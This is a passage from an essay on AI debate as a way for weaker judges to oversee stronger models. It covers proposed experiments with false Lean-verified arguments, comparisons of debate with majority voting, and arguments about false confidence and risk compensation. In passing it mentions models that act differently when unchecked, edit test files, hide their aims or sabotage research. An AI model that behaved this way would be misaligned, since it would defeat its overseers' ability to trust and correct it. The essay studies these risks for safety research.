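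Lean proofs also need some care as an answer key, because Lean can confirm that a formal statement has a valid proof, but people have to confirm that the statement means what the English paper claims. Anders Hansen's team at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof of an earlier OpenAI result, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* makes a more serious complaint, that the Lean code for a later OpenAI result in mathematical physics proves something weaker than the company announced.

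### An experiment to separate the two hypotheses

Lean is valuable here because it can give researchers a reliable answer to a question even when the only known proof is far too long for a person, or a model of limited size, to read. Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines long, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that no human could check it.

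The simplest experiment would be to hold debates about the original manuscripts that still lack Lean proofs and score the judge's verdicts later. This could work because OpenAI has promised to add more Lean proofs and keep earlier versions public. But people will probably formalise the easier manuscripts first, so researchers would have to choose a random sample in advance and get all of it formalised. They would also have few wrong proofs. Even if all 17 of the withdrawn and revised manuscripts had serious errors, the judge's acceptance rate for wrong proofs would have a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points.

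Producing false arguments on demand would be better. The researchers would take a theorem that Lean has verified and train a debater to argue for something that contradicts it. The conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a flaw, even if the researchers can't find it. Other debaters would defend correct proofs of about the same length. The best theorems would be those that surprised mathematicians by being true, so that the judge couldn't guess which side was right from the conclusion alone. The models would need to have finished training before October 2026, or their training data might include the manuscripts and the corrections.

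The arguments would range from about 20 steps to 20,000. The researchers would choose the rules and word limits using only the short arguments, because a developer with uncheckable questions couldn't adjust these settings by checking the answers. They would also plant simple errors in some of the long arguments to find out whether the judge has trouble with hidden flaws or just with length. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

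| False argument | Debate works everywhere | Debate fails on obfuscated arguments | The judge can't handle long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, written by the dishonest debater | Judge rejects it | Judge rejects it | Judge rejects it |
| Long, with a planted error | Judge rejects it | Judge rejects it | Judge often accepts it |
| Long, written by the dishonest debater | Judge rejects it | Judge often accepts it | Judge often accepts it |

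A judge could reject every false proof by rejecting everything, so the researchers would compare how often it accepts correct proofs and false ones. If it accepts 90% of the correct proofs and 40% of the false ones, the difference is 50 percentage points. With 100 correct and 100 false proofs at each length, the margin of error on that difference would be about 11 points, which is small enough to distinguish this judge from one that accepts both kinds equally often.

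A separate model with the same computing budget would check the arguments step by step, without a debate. If the thesis is right, debate should stop working at about the length where this checker can no longer cover the whole argument. Debate that kept working on arguments a hundred times longer would be strong evidence against the thesis, at least in mathematics. It would be weaker evidence about questions such as whether a research plan is sensible, where no program can confirm the answer and people may share a mistaken judgement.

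The researchers could use the same theorems to test whether a model behaves differently when it thinks nobody can check its work. They would tell some copies of the model that Lean will check the answer and tell others that no check is possible, then check both groups' answers. If the second group made more false claims, success on problems the model knows can be checked would be a poor guide to how it behaves on other problems. If the two groups did equally well, the result would be harder to interpret, because a capable model might not believe what the researchers told it.

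## Whether partial success would bring capability without safety

If debate helps only on checkable tasks, a company that trains its models by debate will get better answers on those tasks and no assurance about harder ones. The gain in capability may be modest. The company may also believe it has made its models safer, and take risks it would otherwise have avoided.

### Work that has no answer key

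Debate adds little on the most checkable tasks, because a company with a good answer key can train a model on it directly. In DeepMind's mathematics experiment, a model trained this way reached higher accuracy than the models trained by debate. The method is also simpler, since a program only has to compare the model's final answer with the one in the key.

Debate's commercial value lies in work that has no answer key but that a judge can usually assess correctly with some help. For example, a program may pass all its tests but calculate sales tax in two places, so that someone who later changes one may forget the other. The tests can't detect this, and a judge reading thousands of lines could easily miss it, but a critic can point out both places so that the judge only has to compare them. Similarly, if a summary of a medical report leaves out that the trial ended early, a critic can quote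 the missing sentence from the report.

Kenton and colleagues also include subjective value judgements among the tasks that need debate, but it is less clear that a judge would usually be right about those.

Many valuable products mix questions a judge can settle with questions it can't. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments, which people can't easily grade if they don't understand the science or its implications. A critic could catch a misquoted statistic in such a report, but might not be able to show that the recommended policy would fail. Debate training could then make the statistics more accurate without improving the recommendation. Readers who checked a few statistics would probably trust the recommendation more.

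Nobody knows how large the commercial gain would be. Brown-Cohen and Kenton leave debate training on tasks of this kind to future work.

### Debate without a judge

Capability researchers use "debate" for a different procedure. Several models, often copies of the same one, answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer. The procedure has no weaker judge and doesn't reward a model for exposing another's mistake.

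Early versions of debate involved no training, and their advantage came mostly from using more computation. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that debate did better than a single answer but significantly worse than a majority vote among the same number of independent answers. It suggested that this kind of debate was a way of reaching consistency, with the models doing the voting.

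Newer experiments have mostly had similar results. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small language models in debates with three agents and three rounds. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three sets of questions, but had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared debate with voting in 980 settings with equal token budgets. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of them, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. Debaters use some of their tokens to read each other's answers, so voting's advantage was largest with small budgets and almost disappeared with large ones.

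One exception is in *MADIAVE* (2025), where models had to infer product attributes that a listing doesn't state. With ten model calls each, debate was right 87.91% of the time and a majority vote 86.69%. But debate used more compute for the same number of calls, because each debater also had to read what the others wrote.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, explain mathematically why reading other answers may not help, building on a 2025 model by Choi and colleagues. Suppose six out of ten agents have the right answer, and each agent then copies the answer of a randomly chosen member. On average, 2.4 of the wrong agents will switch to the right answer and 2.4 of the right agents will switch to a wrong one, leaving six right. The group improves only if its members can tell good reasoning from bad, an ability Liu, Chen and colleagues call *private critique*.

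They trained models in this skill using an answer key. The model writes eight solutions to a math problem. In the more successful version, it then reads one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, and answers again. Training rewards both the first answers and the later ones for matching the key.

Compared with ordinary training on the answer key, this raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's single answers from 52.7% to 56.3%, averaged over four sets of competition problems. The accuracy of five-agent debates rose from 53.6% to 61.6%, whereas a vote among the agents' first answers reached only 56.7%.

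However, the debate used two answers per agent and the vote only one. When Liu, Chen and colleagues let the same model vote over up to 32 independent answers, it reached 65.0% without debate. Part of debate's advantage over the five-answer vote may therefore come from the extra answers. The larger vote took more computation than the debate, so the result doesn't show that voting is better when both use the same amount.

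More rounds of debate soon stopped helping on most of the problem sets. Agents that have read the same arguments tend to make the same mistakes, which makes a vote among them less informative. In the formula that Liu, Chen and colleagues use, N agents whose answers have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

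Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, used debate instead of an answer key to train a model. They first found that debate under the usual instructions barely helped, because agents often gave up a right answer to copy a confident wrong one, or preferred whichever explanation was longer. Their new instructions told each agent to explain why its own answer might be wrong, criticise two others, and change its answer only if it could add a new step of reasoning. They then trained a single model to give the answer the group had settled on. Matching that answer earned two points, and good formatting and brevity could each earn up to half a point.

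After one round of this training, six open models gained an average of 8.92 percentage points on GSM-Plus, a set of harder school mathematics problems. Debates between three agents had already produced about 6.5 of those points without training, so the training mainly gave one model roughly the accuracy of the group. That is commercially useful because one model costs less to run than three.

Results on other questions were weaker. One of the six models lost 2.35 points on an easier mathematics set. The published abstract reports an average gain of 5.8 points on all other benchmarks, but in the preprint, which covered fewer benchmarks, gains on questions from outside the training set averaged only about 2.5 points. Srivastava and colleagues also didn't use a majority vote as a baseline, so it's unclear how much the debating itself contributed.

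The methods differ mainly in what they reward:

| Method | What earns the reward | Uses an answer key | Has an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate before a weaker judge | The judge's approval | No | Yes |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Matching the group's answer | No | No |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Matching the answer key | Yes | No |

Rewarding agreement works only if the group is usually right. If two of three agents make the same mistake, training teaches the model to repeat it. Rewarding a critic for beating the proposer encourages it to point out the mistake, but also to invent mistakes. Neither of the capability methods involves a weaker overseer, so their success is little evidence about whether people could supervise a system more capable than themselves.

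### Whether companies already use it

No major AI company appears to have said publicly that it has used debate to train a released model. Companies keep many training details secret, so this is weak evidence that none has.

DeepMind would be an obvious candidate. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that its safety team now focuses more on getting its work into production. They describe helping to add *probes* (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to the company's misuse defences, and building monitoring into agents that Google uses internally. Debate appears in their summary only as research, most of it unpublished at the time.

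Rohin Shah, who leads that team, explained in an interview with Robert Wiblin why production training is hard to change. A company has to produce a single set of model weights that satisfies perhaps a hundred requirements, and a change meant to improve safety can have unexpected effects on other requirements. Debate would be a large change, since it adds a second role to the model and, in DeepMind's experiment, needed careful balancing to work at all.

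Cost is another obstacle. Shah discussed the cost of MONA, another DeepMind method, which removes a model's incentive to carry out multi-step reward hacks. He thought companies could use MONA in production almost immediately, but saw no point in paying for it while training on human feedback or answer keys worked well enough. If companies reason about debate in the same way, they will adopt it when their existing methods stop producing good enough products. Outsiders could then treat adoption as evidence of debate's commercial value, but would learn very little from it about safety.

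Automated alignment researchers, AI systems that would study how to make later systems safe, would have both commercial and safety value. The post *research update rl on debate games shows proposal accuracy* gives improving them as its main motivation for debate training. If debate made them better at writing code and running experiments but no better at judging whether a new model was safe, a company could build that model sooner without knowing more about its safety.

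### Collman and Shah on false confidence

In 2024, DeepMind researchers published a post about their experiments with language-model judges. Joe Collman asked in the comments why they thought such research made people safer. His exchange with Shah, a co-author of the study, appears in *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*.

Collman expected that before work on debate produced a method that really worked, it would produce one that seemed to work and then failed catastrophically. He accepted that debate might eliminate some kinds of failure, but he worried that people who trusted it would take risks they would otherwise avoid, and that this could outweigh the benefit. He said several times that he might be wrong.

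Shah replied that this looked like an argument against all safety work. Any method will leave some dangerous failures, but removing others still lowers the chance of disaster unless people become much more reckless in response. He thought the argument would imply that most safety work in other fields had done harm, which seemed clearly false.

Shah also had a more limited goal than Collman's question suggested. He usually thinks about making debate last until AI systems make human researchers obsolete, rather than until superintelligence. He thought it might plausibly last longer if powerful AI systems eventually took over as judges.

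AI systems can replace human researchers only if they can judge which results to trust and which problems everyone has missed. If debate can't train them to make these judgments well, it may stop working before people can safely hand over the research.

### When people take more risks

Shah separated two arguments that Collman had combined. One is *risk compensation*, in which people take more risks because a safety measure makes them feel protected.

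Suppose a company gives an AI agent one job with a 4% chance of causing a disaster, and debate reduces that chance to 2%. If the company responds by giving the agent two such jobs, the total risk is again about 4%. With three jobs, it is nearly 6%, so the company would have been safer giving the agent one job without debate.

Shah suspected that the people who introduced seat belts spent little time worrying that drivers would become careless, and he saw no reason to treat AI differently. Collman agreed that safety work in other fields had generally reduced risk without much thought about whether people would respond by taking more risks. But he argued that AI is different because companies can build AI systems without understanding them, and a single failure could be irreversible. In other fields, people can usually correct their estimates of a risk after something goes wrong.

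Shah answered that these differences didn't explain why people would react so strongly to a safety measure. Collman replied that perceived risk could fall much further than actual risk, because a method may deal with the problems people understand but not the ones they have overlooked.

Collman's argument is strongest if the thesis is true. The company in the example would test debate on questions whose answers it knows and find that debate halves the risk. If debate does nothing for a job that depends on uncheckable questions, that job's risk is still 4%. A company that doubled the number of such jobs would raise its total risk to nearly 8% while believing it was still about 4%. Car makers are less likely to make this mistake for long, because accident records eventually show whether a safety feature works.

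Some evidence suggests that AI assistance can make people too trusting. Shah and Farquhar summarise a DeepMind study of people checking facts in AI-written text. Evidence found by an AI helped them a lot, but also showing them the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and judge less accurately. A debate judge also reads an AI's reasoning, and that reasoning is written to persuade. But the study measured trust in individual answers, not how much risk a company takes after adopting a training method.

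The argument is weaker on how companies would respond. Collman did not estimate how much extra risk they would take, and Shah doubted that they would change course much. He thought more capable systems would arrive nearly as fast if everyone immediately stopped working on safe AI. Even if he is right about the industry's overall pace, safety research could have more effect on individual decisions. The UK AI Security Institute's safety case sketch, for instance, would use evidence from debate to justify letting an agent do research inside a company. Someone who accepted that evidence too readily would be making the mistake Collman feared.

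The forum post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* objects to scalable oversight mainly because it is circular, since people need trustworthy AI systems to help them check whether AI systems are trustworthy. The post presents this as a more serious problem than the possibility that such research makes AI more capable. It also suggests deploying a system only if people judge it safe both with and without AI help. This precaution would keep a persuasive debate from overriding a person's doubts, but it would add little on questions where people have no idea what to think without help.

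### When weak measures displace strong ones

The second argument is about *opportunity cost*. Even if debate never makes anyone reckless, its apparent success could weaken support for stricter measures, such as an international agreement to slow AI development. Collman saw this as part of risk compensation because he counted failing to pursue stricter measures as a risky action in itself. Shah thought the two should be kept apart because risk compensation depends on how people behave once they have a safety measure, while opportunity cost depends on what they could realistically have had instead.

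Shah named three things to consider: how much people would give up for safety, how much time remains, and whether the stricter measure is feasible. He was fairly optimistic about the first two and pessimistic about the third. He put the chance of a complete ban on frontier AI research below 5%, and thought perhaps he should say below 1%. Collman didn't find these figures foolish. He added a fourth consideration, how much safety each option would provide, and believed debate would provide much less than Shah expected.

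Suppose a ban has a 5% chance of happening and would remove the danger completely. If enthusiasm for debate lowers that chance to 4%, debate only has to remove about 1% of the risk in a world without a ban to compensate. But if the ban had a 50% chance and debate lowered it to 40%, debate would have to remove about 17%. So if strict measures are as unlikely as Shah thinks, debate would compensate for making them less likely unless it provides almost no safety.

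Collman thinks partial success may bring capability without safety. He expects disaster to remain very likely without impressive international coordination, even if people do as much technical work on current lines as is realistic. He worries that a method like debate would hide the symptoms of deeper problems and so remove the near misses that might persuade governments to act. For example, if a critic caught every crude attempt by a company's models to edit a test file, the company would have fewer embarrassing incidents, even if the models had become better at hiding their real aims.

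Shah agreed that someone who thinks technical work can't succeed without such coordination should consider much of that work, including debate, harmful. He doesn't hold that view. In his interview with Wiblin, he said there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will end up with catastrophically different goals by default. If disaster is far from certain, removing some of its causes is worthwhile even if others remain. Their disagreement about debate is therefore largely about how dangerous AI is without it, and experiments on debate can't settle that.

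The thesis is also compatible with both. If debate works only within a limited range, it could still prevent many ordinary failures there. Collman acknowledged that this might avert some early disasters and give people more time to find a better strategy. He would have been quite keen on debate research if he had expected people to have 25 years to get things right.

### Whether anyone would notice the limit

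False confidence would be much less dangerous if people could tell when debate had stopped working. Collman wrote that even a method with a 5% chance of success would obviously be worth having if people noticed its failure in the other 95% of cases and changed course. He wanted researchers to spend more time looking for ways debate could fail catastrophically and less time raising benchmark scores.

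Another researcher, Fabien Roger, was more hopeful in the same discussion. He thought debate could probably control systems slightly smarter than people if no single mistake mattered much and training explored enough alternatives. Even a system with hidden aims would then have to argue as convincingly as it could on most questions, because training would eliminate other behaviour. He also expected that, with enough practice as a judge, he would learn more from watching two much smarter people debate a technical subject than from thinking about it alone. This is plausible when one debater can find the other's mistake, but an obfuscated argument is designed to prevent that.

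Roger proposed testing these assumptions by training AI systems to sabotage research in fields that resemble AI alignment, despite a company's safeguards. The researchers would know that the systems were trying to sabotage the work, so they could measure how often the safeguards missed the sabotage. If debate missed sabotage that people discovered only later, a company would have a specific reason to keep its agents away from similar work. A good result would be less conclusive, because the company would still have to decide whether its own research was similar enough to the test.
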